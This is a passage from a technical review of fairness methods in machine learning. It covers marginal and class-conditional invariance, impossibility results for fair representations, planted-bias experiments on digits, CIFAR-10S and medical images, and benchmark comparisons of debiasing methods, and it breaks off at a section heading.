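A classifier built on a representation z uses no other information about the applicant. If z has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything computed from it, including the score and the decision at every cut-off. Marginal invariance therefore implies demographic parity, so the base-rate bound applies. Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds by the same reasoning, applied separately to people who would repay and people who would default.

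Invariance guarantees equal approval rates but is a stricter requirement, because the rates can match at one cut-off while the groups' scores have quite different distributions. A constraint on the decisions can therefore equalise approval rates without invariance.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared what happens to the two kinds of invariance when base rates change. Suppose z is a single bit, equal to 1 for 80% of good borrowers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. This is class-conditional invariance. If 60% of each group would repay, 52% of each group has a 1, so marginal invariance holds as well. Now suppose the base rate in group B falls to 0.30, while good borrowers and defaulters look the same as before. The share of group B with a 1 falls to

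0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

Marginal invariance no longer holds, and a lender who approves everyone with a 1 now has an approval gap of 21 points. Class-conditional invariance still holds because nothing has changed among good borrowers or among defaulters.

Each kind of invariance also rules out other fairness measures. When the groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same false-positive rate (FPR), the approval gap is

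(π_A − π_B)(TPR − FPR)

which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 here. If base rates differ, the gap vanishes only when the lender approves defaulters as often as good borrowers. No useful classifier can then satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

Another common requirement is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. The average calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate. Marginal invariance makes the averages equal, so it conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ. Class-conditional invariance generally conflicts with calibration too. In the example, 92% of group A applicants with a 1 would repay, but only 77% of those in group B.

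Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, but they describe a danger in the class-conditional kind. If doctors diagnose a disease later in one group, patients with the disease in that group will tend to be more seriously ill. Forcing the representation of patients with the disease to have the same distribution in every group can then hide how severe a case is.

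### Why complete removal usually has a price

Jones and colleagues proved a result that also covers biases other than a difference in base rates, but it does not quantify the loss in accuracy. They divide the input into features caused by the true condition and features caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

Suppose that plain training would encode skin colour and that a debiasing method removes it. Jones and colleagues assume that plain training ignores anything that doesn't help, so skin colour must improve predictions on the training data even when the lesion's features are known. If the test data have the same distribution, skin colour must improve predictions there too. After debiasing, the network can use only the lesion's features, so it loses some information about the label on the test data.

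The argument is valid for an ideal learner with unlimited data, but real networks may not ignore useless information. Parikh and colleagues found that all their models trained in the standard way encoded more about group membership than accurate prediction required. Removing the excess might not lower accuracy, and might even raise it by reducing overfitting. Jones and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it matters for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets. In their tests with training and test data from the same distribution, removing group information left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

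The proof also assumes that features caused by the true condition reveal nothing about the group, which is false when base rates differ. If group A repays more often than group B, a feature that perfectly predicts repayment will be more common in group A, so a network could encode group membership without using any group-specific feature. The conclusion still holds, because the base-rate bound would then apply to complete removal.

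The proof covers any loss of information about the label, which may not reduce accuracy. Suppose an applicant's postcode raises the estimated chance of repayment from 70% to 80%, and the lender would approve the applicant at either estimate. A model that ignores the postcode loses information, but the decision stays the same. The proof also covers only complete removal, so it doesn't apply to a method that removes just the part that is useless for predicting the label. The proof is a good reason not to expect complete removal to improve accuracy on data like the training data, but it doesn't show that accuracy will fall noticeably.

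### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these results measure performance against the recorded labels. Suppose 600 people in each group repaid, but one branch wrongly recorded 300 of group B's repayments as defaults. The recorded base rates are still 0.60 and 0.30, so demographic parity still limits accuracy on the records to 85%. Accuracy on what people actually did can be higher or lower than that.

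| Decisions | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the records exactly | 600 | 300 | 100% | 85% |
| Also approve the 300 mislabelled borrowers | 600 | 600 | 85% | 100% |
| Also approve 300 real defaulters in B | 600 | 600 | 85% | 70% |
| Instead reject 300 good borrowers in A | 300 | 300 | 85% | 70% |

The last three rows satisfy demographic parity and appear equally accurate when measured against the records. In the second row, accuracy appears to fall by 15 points but actually rises by 15, because every decision that contradicts the records is correct. In the other two, enforcing parity makes things worse. If the recording errors fell at random among group B's good borrowers, those borrowers would still tend to score above real defaulters, and approving more people from the top of the ranking would mostly correct mistakes.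 If the errors followed a pattern that the model has learned, such as one tied to the branch, the ranking may be wrong.

Class-conditional invariance does not help here, because equalized odds relies on the recorded labels. Parikh and colleagues' preference for this kind of invariance therefore depends on trustworthy labels.

There is some evidence that fairness can raise true accuracy outside invented examples. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and less biased labels for the same people, and trained the methods on the biased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the less biased ones. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones. The results are averages over five random splits of a single dataset.

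The benefit depends on what is wrong with the data. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an experiment by Wick and colleagues, who argue that accuracy and fairness do not really conflict. They added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and tested six models on biased and unbiased data. The results supported their claim, but under selection bias every fairness method failed except a semi-supervised one, which also learns from unlabelled examples. Selection bias arises when a dataset leaves out some kinds of people more than others, for instance because a lender kept no record of many of group B's good borrowers.

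*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) offers a more direct remedy. It assumes that the true labels are hidden, and that whoever recorded the data was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. If so, training on suitably reweighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels. A lender still needs outside evidence for these assumptions, because the records alone can't show whether group B really repays less often.

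### Representations meant to be fair on every task

LAFTR's designers wanted to remove bias from data once, then pass the result to buyers whose purposes they didn't know. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every purpose.

Demographic parity is hard to guarantee because approval rates depend on who applies. Any rule that approves some people and rejects others must approve somebody in one group and reject somebody in the other. If the population contained only people like these two, the approval gap would be 100 points. A representation that permits even one such rule therefore can't guarantee parity in every population. Such a population is unlikely in practice, but in the earlier example a much more ordinary change, a fall in group B's base rate, produced a gap of 21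 points.

A guarantee of equalized odds can fail even when the population stays the same. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay and which will stay customers for five years. Its representation allows perfect predictions of both, and every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. The perfect predictor of staying must therefore satisfy equalized odds for repayment. This requires the share of borrowers who stay to be the same in both groups among those who repay, and also among those who default. With the tasks swapped, the share who repay must match across groups among those who stay, and also among those who leave.

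Together these conditions fix the proportions of the four kinds of applicant, so both groups must have the same mix and the same base rates. If base rates differ on either task, no such representation exists, except in the trivial case where one label is the reverse of the other. Lechner and colleagues point out that this gives a negative answer to two open questions raised by Creager and colleagues. The result is consistent with LAFTR's success in narrowing the gaps on ten insurance tasks, because neither LAFTR's predictions nor its fairness were perfect.

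A representation can protect against a user who is not trusted to be fair. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, argue that this is a different problem from training a fair classifier. They call the loss from this protection the cost of mistrust, which is the difference between the best combination of accuracy and fairness available from the original data and the best available from the cleaned data.

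*Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) gives an exact formula for the loss from using a cleaned representation instead of the original data. The loss is zero if the best rule for the original data gives the same decision to everybody who shares a representation. If two applicants share a representation but that rule would approve one and reject the other, the lender has to treat them alike and may lose accuracy, fairness or both. In theory, then, a trusted lender does at least as well by applying a fairness constraint to the original data. This assumes that training finds the best rule, which the experiments with constrained networks give reason to doubt.

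### Limits on approximate fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extended these results to longer lists of fairness measures. Many of these measures compare an average between groups, such as the approval rate. The theorem shows that if the groups' data differ at all, a classifier that passes any finite list of such comparisons will still fail another. For instance, two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates, as in the example drawn from Agarwal and colleagues' objection.

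The result correctly shows that no finite list can prove two groups identical. However, it counts every difference in the data as potential unfairness, even a difference in something irrelevant to the decision. A short list may still cover every difference that matters to a particular lender.

The paper also proves that when base rates differ, a representation that is invariant both marginally and within each class carries no information about the label. This extends the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds from decisions to representations. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that fair feature learning, as usually posed, is impossible. That conclusion seems too strong, because methods such as LAFTR usually aim for only one kind of invariance.

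Their formula for approximate fairness is more useful. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires in each group that

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π_A − π_B|

Here ε is the approval gap and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The left side measures how well the decisions separate good borrowers from defaulters. The original loan model has a separation of 0.85 in group A, so ε + ρ must be at least 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. Its actual value is 0.285 + 0.10 = 0.385, so the proof does not rule out a fairer model that separates the applicants equally well. The one-bit representation, with base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, has a separation of 0.70 and an approval gap of 0.21, which puts it exactly at the limit.

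A rule can be at the limit and still be undesirable. If the lender used the one-bit rule but turned away half of all applicants at random, the approval gap would fall to 0.105 and the separation to 0.35, which is still exactly at the limit. But this is levelling down, because half of the good borrowers who would have received loans would lose them.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared several methods with this limit on Adult, Compas and income data from California. Most of the results for adversarial training, the fair autoencoder and the clustering method of Zemel and colleagues fell well short of it. Randomised cut-offs, chosen separately for each group, followed the limit until any further gain in separation required unequal error rates. The reduction method of Agarwal and colleagues came close to the best achievable results when the permitted gap was small.

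The separate cut-offs have an advantage because they use each applicant's group, and no method can predict every outcome from these data. Even so, the better results on the same datasets suggest that unequal base rates explain only part of the accuracy the representation methods lost.

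## Experiments in which the bias was planted

According to the proofs, removing an attribute completely tends to lower accuracy when the test data resemble the training data. Removal can raise accuracy when the training data contain a bias that the test data lack, but such datasets are rare. Researchers seldom know every bias in real data, and Jones and colleagues point out that anyone with an unbiased dataset could train on it instead.

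Many researchers therefore plant a bias themselves. They alter the training data so that some attribute correlates with the label, then test on data where that correlation is absent or has a different strength. The drop in test accuracy under plain training shows how much harm the bias does, and a debiasing method works to the extent that it recovers the lost accuracy. Learning from Failure and feature swapping were first tested on data of this kind.

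Success on a planted bias shows that a method can work, but the method may still fail on a real one. The experimenter knows exactly what was planted and has a perfect record of it, whereas a hospital's data may combine several biases that nobody has identified.

### Coloured digits

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own colour. Each training image got a random shade close to its digit's colour, and each test image got a shade close to one of the ten colours, chosen at random. The variance of the shades controlled the strength of the bias, which was strongest at 0.02 and weakest at 0.05. In the version used for *Learning from Failure*, a small share of the training images had a colour other than their digit's own.

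The method trains an adversary to predict the colour from the representation, and uses gradient reversal to train the encoder to make that prediction fail. An extra term rewards the encoder when the adversary assigns similar probabilities to the colours. The program computes the colour from the image, so nobody has to label it.

Kim and colleagues published their results on the digits as a graph. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) give the numbers alongside their own results in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*. The confusion loss in the table is an older method that trains the encoder until the adversary gives every colour the same probability.

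| Accuracy on randomly coloured digits | Variance 0.02 | Variance 0.03 | Variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.6% | 66.4% | 87.0% |
| Confusion loss | 67.6% | 79.4% | 91.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.8% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 86.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% |

Kim and colleagues' network did about as well as one trained and tested on greyscale digits, which contain hardly any colour information. This is a clear success for adversarial removal. Ragonesi and colleagues object, however, that the earlier paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs or explain how to choose the weights on the adversary's terms. These weights are difficult to choose because validation data would normally have the same bias as the training data.

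The proposed method replaces the adversary with a network that estimates the mutual information between representation and colour. This network doesn't compete with the encoder, so it can take 80 training steps for each encoder step without weakening the encoder's gradients. The method gives the mutual information term the largest weight at which the model still fits the training data. Even so, accuracy at the strongest bias had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over three runs.

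Neither method can have removed the colour completely. In the training data a digit's shape reveals its usual colour, so a representation with no information about colour would also have no information about the digit. Kim and colleagues report that their adversary could no longer predict the colour by the end of training, but a stronger one could have predicted it from the shape. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from partial removal. Parikh and colleagues suspect the same of many earlier successes.

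### Animals, faces and several biases at once

Kim and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Their method raised accuracy from 75.0% with plain training to 90.3%, and from 66.5% to 87.3% when they swapped the training and test sets. Converting the images to greyscale helped less, because greyscale still shows whether an animal is bright or dark.

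The gains were smaller on faces, where the task was to recognise a person's gender after training on women under 30 and men aged 40 or over. Removing age information raised accuracy on older women and younger men from 59.9% to 68.0%, when guessing would give 50%. With the training and test sets swapped, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 64.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to age and gender not being completely independent, so that removing information about one discards something useful about the other. They conclude that developers need to understand a bias before they remove it.

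A single planted bias may also be too easy a test. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, placed each digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid and planted seven biases, including the digit's colour, its position, the background and the shapes in the other cells. Each of these had the value paired with the digit in 70% of the training images. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 42.0% with plain training, 40.6% with Kim and colleagues' method, 27.2% with Group DRO, which needs attribute labels, and 56.6% with Learning from Failure, which uses none.

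### Colour and greyscale photographs

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, created CIFAR-10S by planting a bias in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They converted 5% of the training images to greyscale in five of the classes and 95% in the other five. Half of all training images were therefore in colour, but colour was a strong clue to the class. The test set contained every test photograph in both colour and greyscale.

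With plain training, a network classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. A network trained only on greyscale images classified 93.0% of the same test images correctly. The first network had more information to learn from but did worse because it used colour as a shortcut.

The table compares several remedies. The bias score measures how unevenly each class's predictions are split between the colour and greyscale copies, from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (the most uneven).

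| Method | Accuracy, both versions (%) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.5 | 0.074 |
| Showing rare examples more often | 89.1 | 0.066 |
| Adversary with confusion loss | 83.8 | 0.101 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal and projection | 84.1 | 0.094 |
| One output for each pair of class and version | 90.3 | 0.040 |
| Separate heads for colour and greyscale | 92.0 | 0.004 |

Both adversarial methods, the second of which uses Zhang and colleagues' projected update, worsened both accuracy and bias. Wang and colleagues blame redundant encoding, because removing every clue to the attribute can also remove features that the task requires. Their plots of the representation showed that the adversary mixed colour images with greyscale ones, as intended, but also blurred the boundaries between classes.

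A test of this explanation used a network trained only on colour images, whose training did not require it to distinguish colour from greyscale. A simple probe could still tell the two apart from the network's representation with 82% accuracy. The features that help recognise objects evidently carry some information about colour, so an encoder that has to remove that information may also lose some of what it needs for recognition.

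The planted link also creates a conflict between hiding colour and telling the classes apart. Knowing the class of a training image is enough to guess whether it is in colour with 95% accuracy, so a representation that fully hid colour on these data couldn't separate the five mostly coloured classes from the other five. Class-conditional invariance would avoid this conflict because it compares colour and greyscale images only within a class.

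The most successful method uses one shared representation with two heads, one for colour images and one for greyscale, and doesn't try to hide colour. Each training image updates only the head for its own version. Colour is constant within each version, so it can't help a head distinguish the classes. However, the colour head is trained on 4,750 examples of each mostly coloured class and only 250 of each of the others, and the greyscale head on the reverse. Using only the head that matches the test image gave 88.9% accuracy. Adding the two heads' scores gave 92.0%, probably because their opposite biases largely cancel. The method needs the attribute during training but not for prediction.

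Separate heads need enough data, however. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) tried them on a smaller version of CIFAR-10S, where accuracy on colour images was 59.3%, compared with 92.4% on the full data. It also reports a 575% increase in the bias score, but this is small in absolute terms, from 0.004 to about 0.027.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that colour is a poor stand-in for gender. Their colour and greyscale images are strictly separate, easy to tell apart and differ by a simple calculation, none of which is true of gender. They therefore repeated the test with other attributes, in one case replacing the greyscale images with ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Plain training reached 79.4%, the two adversaries 74.1% and 73.1%, and separate heads 83.5%.

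They also checked the ranking on CelebA, whose bias was not planted. They trained networks to recognise facial attributes and weighted the test results so that men and women counted equally. Mean average precision was 74.7% with plain training, 71.9% with an adversary and 76.3% with separate heads. These three methods ranked in the same order as in the planted tests. But oversampling rare examples did best, at 77.6%, although it had done worse than plain training on the ImageNet version. The best method in a planted test may therefore not be the best on real data.

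### Three kinds of bias in medical images

Jones and colleagues studied whether bias removal depends on the kind of bias. They used five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin conditions and one of the back of the eye. Each network classified patients as having a disease or not. The attribute was sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute.

They created three biased versions of each training set by altering half of the positive cases in one group:

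- For a difference in presentation (how the disease looks), they blurred the images.
- For a difference in prevalence, they deleted the cases.
- For a difference in labelling, they marked the cases as healthy.

They trained on these versions and on the original data, and always tested on unaltered images. They compared plain training with Kim and colleagues' adversarial method and with a class-conditional adversary, using five random seeds for each combination, or 660 runs in total.

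With no planted bias, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups, for all eleven pairs. With planted bias, removal mainly helped when the bias was in presentation and a separate classifier could easily predict the attribute from the image. In those cases, accuracy improved for the group with the altered images. Removal helped little when the bias came from deleted or mislabelled cases. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal substantially lowered accuracy in both groups, whatever the bias.

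Jones and colleagues suggest that a network can discard an attribute cleanly when it is easy to see in the image. A faint attribute may be entangled with the signs of disease, so removing it also damages those signs. The bias also harms a plainly trained network less in that case, because the network can't easily use an attribute it can barely detect.

A difference in base rates may explain part of the contrast between the three biases. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in each group have the disease. Blurring leaves the recorded base rate in the altered group at 0.30, but mislabelling half of its cases lowers the rate to 0.15, and deleting half lowers it to 150 out of 850, or 0.18. After mislabelling or deletion, marginal invariance therefore conflicts with the recorded labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the class-conditional adversary showed the same pattern.

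The two conditions also do not explain why removal worked on coloured digits but not on CIFAR-10S. In both datasets the attribute is easy to read and the planted bias is a difference in prevalence. A more likely reason is that the bias did more harm on coloured digits. With plain training, the network classified fewer than half of the most biased digits correctly. On CIFAR-10S, its accuracy was only a few points below that of a network without the shortcut, so removal had much less accuracy to recover.

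Two features of the design may have affected the results. Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased, although they may also contain biases. They also used the same training settings for all eleven pairs, although the best weight on an adversary usually varies from task to task. Their results are good evidence against applying bias removal by default, but weaker evidence of what careful tuning could achieve.

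### Altered base rates

In their experiments of September 2026, Parikh and colleagues instead altered the base rates in both the training and test data, so removal could not improve test results by correcting a bias absent from the test data. The experiments measure how much each kind of invariance reduces performance when the groups really differ.

They ran 1,800 tests on five datasets of personal, financial or neighbourhood records. Each dataset came in four versions, one with its natural base rates, one with equal base rates, and two with half or three quarters of the positive cases deleted from the group that had fewer of them. Another 60 runs used chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). To remove the attribute, they mainly used fair normalizing flows, which model each group's distribution and learn to bring the distributions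 together. In their X-ray tests, adversarial training had left patients' sex almost fully readable.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), called AUC earlier. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off on a model's scores. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

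The table shows the results after half of the positive cases in one group were deleted. Each cell lists the results for plain training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order, at the strongest setting.

| Data | AUROC | Gap in positive predictions | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
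| US crime data | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit data | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| Compas | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

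The Dutch census task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation, which was true of 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the altered training data. Marginal invariance nearly closed the gap in positive predictions, but accuracy fell from 82% to 64%. If the two groups were equally large, always predicting the more common outcome would be 59% accurate, and the base-rate bound would limit accuracy to at most 79%, which would require perfect information. Class-conditional invariance kept accuracy at 81% and slightly reduced an equalized-odds gap that was already small.

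Part of the fall in AUROC on the Dutch data comes from the way the measure works. It compares positive and negative cases from the whole population, so a model gains by scoring men above women. In two groups of equal size with these base rates, 76% of the positive cases and 32% of the negative cases would be men. A model that knew only a person's sex would then have an AUROC of

½ (1 + 0.76 − 0.32) = 0.72

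Marginal invariance rules out this advantage, so a lower AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks people worse within each sex. However, the large rise in the equalized-odds gap shows that its error rates became much less equal between the sexes.

Class-conditional invariance looks better throughout the table. It lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and reduced the equalized-odds gap on every dataset except the crime data, where one group had too few test cases for a reliable estimate.

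The equalized-odds results also depend on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on validation data. With that cut-off, marginal invariance had an equalized-odds gap of 0.40 on Adult, compared with 0.28 for plain training. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.39. The gap for marginal invariance was small because the model rarely gave anyone a score above 0.5, and when a model predicts almost no positives, its error rates can't differ much between groups.

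In another test, they trained models on data with equal base rates, then made the rates increasingly unequal in the test data. The marginal method's gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19, so the parity it achieved in training didn't last. The class-conditional method's equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while its gap in positive predictions grew from 0.01 to 0.32 as the base rates diverged. Both results are consistent with the proofs.

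On the X-rays, either kind of invariance lowered AUROC by only about 0.01. One reason is that the base rates differed by only about 10 points for edema and 8 for cardiomegaly, much less than in the Dutch data. Another is that the patient's sex was only partly removed from the representation. Probes predicted it with an AUROC of 0.98 after plain training and still reached about 0.60 to 0.64 after the strongest removal.

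Stronger removal wasn't always better by the equalized-odds measure. For edema, the gap was 0.10 with plain training, 0.02 with marginal alignment at a strength of 0.50, and 0.05 at a strength of 0.95. For cardiomegaly, the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and then rose to 0.05. In both tasks, pushing further towards equal positive predictions brought back some of the difference in error rates that moderate alignment had removed.

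## Comparisons on public datasets and across repeated runs

Public datasets such as Adult and CelebA contain biases that nobody planted, which makes them a more realistic test. However, most of the results so far on these datasets come from each method's own inventors, who prepared the data, tuned the competing methods and chose the measures. Even accuracy is hard to compare under these conditions. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, point out that accuracy figures for Adult differ by up to 17 percentage points between well-known papers. (Their lead author, Xiaotian Han, is not the Han who proposed diverse adversaries.)

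### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han, Chi and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark to compare the methods using the same data preparation and the same rule for when to stop training. They carried out 45,079 training runs, which took 14,428 hours of GPU time. Four of the 14 prediction tasks use photographs of faces. The other ten use tables of personal records, including Adult, Compas, a set of German credit records and five tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), a more recent US census survey.

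The benchmark compares plain training with seven methods. Three penalize the difference in average scores between groups, one measuring it over everyone, one among positive cases only, and one separately among positive and negative cases. Two others, the Prejudice Remover and HSIC, are applied to the predictions. The last two are adversarial: LAFTR, and a version of adversarial debiasing in which the adversary receives only the model's predictions, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. The benchmark includes no disentanglement methods, so it compares only two of the three families.

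Each method has a weight that sets how strongly it favours fairness, and Han, Chi and colleagues trained models across a range of weights. They tried 14 values from 0.2 to 4 for the score penalties and adversarial debiasing, 15 from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC, and 10 from 0.1 to 5 for LAFTR. They expressed every result relative to plain training on the same data, which let them plot results from very different datasets together. A model at (0.98, 0.30), for example, would keep 98% of plain training's accuracy and 30% of its gap.

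HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It did particularly well on tabular data but fell behind on both measures on images. For most methods, putting more weight on the fairness objective produced a smaller fairness gap, so a developer can choose roughly how much accuracy to give up. But adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and changing its weight had little predictable effect.

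HSIC did well in the trade-off plots, but they measure fairness only by demographic parity, using the gap in positive predictions and the distance between the groups' score distributions. In the Adult results from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, HSIC nearly closed the gap in positive predictions but widened the gap in true-positive rates. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that HSIC is the best choice for a developer who wants equal opportunity.

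Han, Chi and colleagues also tracked accuracy and fairness during training. On tables and images, fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did. LAFTR had the most stable fairness of all the methods even though it is adversarial, so the poor results of one adversarial method don't extend to all of them. One possible reason for LAFTR's stability is that it must also reconstruct the input, which may limit how far its representation can drift, but the benchmark did not test this.

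Another test involved recognising toxic online comments. According to the main text of *FFB*, accuracy was less stable than fairness on this dataset, the reverse of the pattern on tabular data and images. The plot's caption describes the opposite, so the finding is uncertain. Adjusting the weights also did not change the gap in positive predictions on this dataset.

Han, Chi and colleagues tried nine image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million parameters and saw no consistent change in accuracy or fairness as the networks got larger.

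### Datasets with little bias to remove

A debiasing method can only show an improvement if plain training produces a gap. Han, Chi and colleagues measured this gap over ten runs with different random seeds and train-test splits. The table gives some of their results, with standard deviations.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy (%) | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Gap in true-positive rate (points) |
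|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractiveness, by sex | 78.2 ± 0.4 | 52.4 ± 1.3 | 35.5 ± 1.8 |
| Adult, income, by sex | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| Compas, reoffending, by sex | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 4.7 |
| ACS, income, by sex | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| German credit, by sex | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |
| KDD Census, income, by race | 94.5 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
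| ACS, change of address, by sex | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

On the last two tasks there is almost nothing to correct. The German credit data have a larger gap, but it changes greatly from run to run because the dataset contains only 1,000 people. If a fifth of them form the test set, it has about 62 members of the smaller group and 138 of the larger. Suppose a model approves 70% of each group on average. The standard error of the measured gap is then

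√( 0.7 × 0.3 × (1/62 + 1/138) ) ≈ 0.07

or 7 points, about the size of the gap itself. A method tested on one division of these data could easily appear to remove a bias that was never there.

A dataset may also suit one measure but not another. The ACS income task has a clear gap in positive predictions but a gap of less than 2 points in true-positive rates, so it is of little use for testing methods for equal opportunity.

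### Adversarial debiasing on Adult

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* also includes results for adversarial debiasing on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. The table lists them alongside the results for plain training and for the penalty on the gap in mean scores.

| | Accuracy (%) | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Gap in true-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
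| Adversarial debiasing | 81.58 ± 1.26 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Score penalty | 82.42 ± 0.39 | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |

On average, the adversary lowered accuracy by 4 points and did not change the gap in positive predictions. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, some runs probably narrowed the gap substantially while others widened it. The penalty almost closed this gap, with a smaller loss of accuracy and much less variation, but it left a larger gap in true-positive rates than the adversary did.

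The paper promotes a rival method, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, so its authors had little reason to search hard for settings that would help the adversary. Zhang and colleagues lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on Adult when they aimed for equalized odds, though they needed a special schedule for the adversary's weight. But the Fair Fairness Benchmark found the same scattered results across many weights, and its authors weren't promoting any of the methods they compared. Adversarial debiasing on a model's predictions therefore seems unreliable on tabular data, at least without careful tuning.

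### Other benchmarks

Several other benchmarks found that no method is best everywhere. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022), Han, Shen and colleagues, a team that includes the inventors of diverse adversaries, compared eight methods on text. They varied the training data while keeping the test data fixed. For instance, in the dataset of tweets on which diverse adversaries had been tested, they changed the share of happy tweets written in African American English from 20% to 80%.

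Plain training became less accurate and less fair as the link between dialect and mood grew stronger. Most of the debiasing methods, including a single adversary, diverse adversaries and simple reweighting of the data, performed about equally well at every strength of the link. The exception was a method that removes the attribute from a finished representation by linear projection. Methods that corrected imbalances in both the labels and the groups were generally more robust, but less effective with many classes. Han, Shen and colleagues conclude that tests on the standard datasets alone can't support general statements about which method works.

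Comparisons like these also depend on how the researchers pick one model from the many they train. Han, Shen and colleagues chose the model closest to an ideal point with the highest possible accuracy and fairness. If the ideal is 1 on both scales, a model with an accuracy of 0.75 and a fairness of 0.90 is at a distance of

√( 0.25² + 0.10² ) ≈ 0.27

A model with an accuracy of 0.72 and a fairness of 0.95 is slightly further away, at 0.28, so this rule rejects it. A developer who cares more about fairness might reasonably choose it.

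Choosing plain models in this way can make debiasing methods look unnecessary. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) averages five runs for each combination of image dataset and method, and found that well-tuned plain training matched or beat specialised methods in many cases. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers chose plain models by distance from the ideal point and debiased models by a different rule. Still, it suggests that some published gains come from comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline. In the same benchmark, RandAug, which randomly distorts training images and was not designed for fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets, while penalties had pronounced trade-offs.

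Reddy and colleagues published an earlier benchmark in 2021. According to Han, Chi and colleagues, it covers only adversarial methods, and its data include a synthetic dataset and a variant of the MNIST digits. It therefore can't be used to determine how adversarial methods compare with penalties on records of real people.

Many methods also can't be compared directly because they were built for different purposes. *ABCFair*, the source of the earlier results on school performance, addresses this with software that lets researchers set up a comparison to suit a particular purpose. The published tests cover ten methods on six tabular datasets and consider only differences between groups, so a method could score well even if it treated similar people within one group very differently.

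### How much fairness changes from run to run

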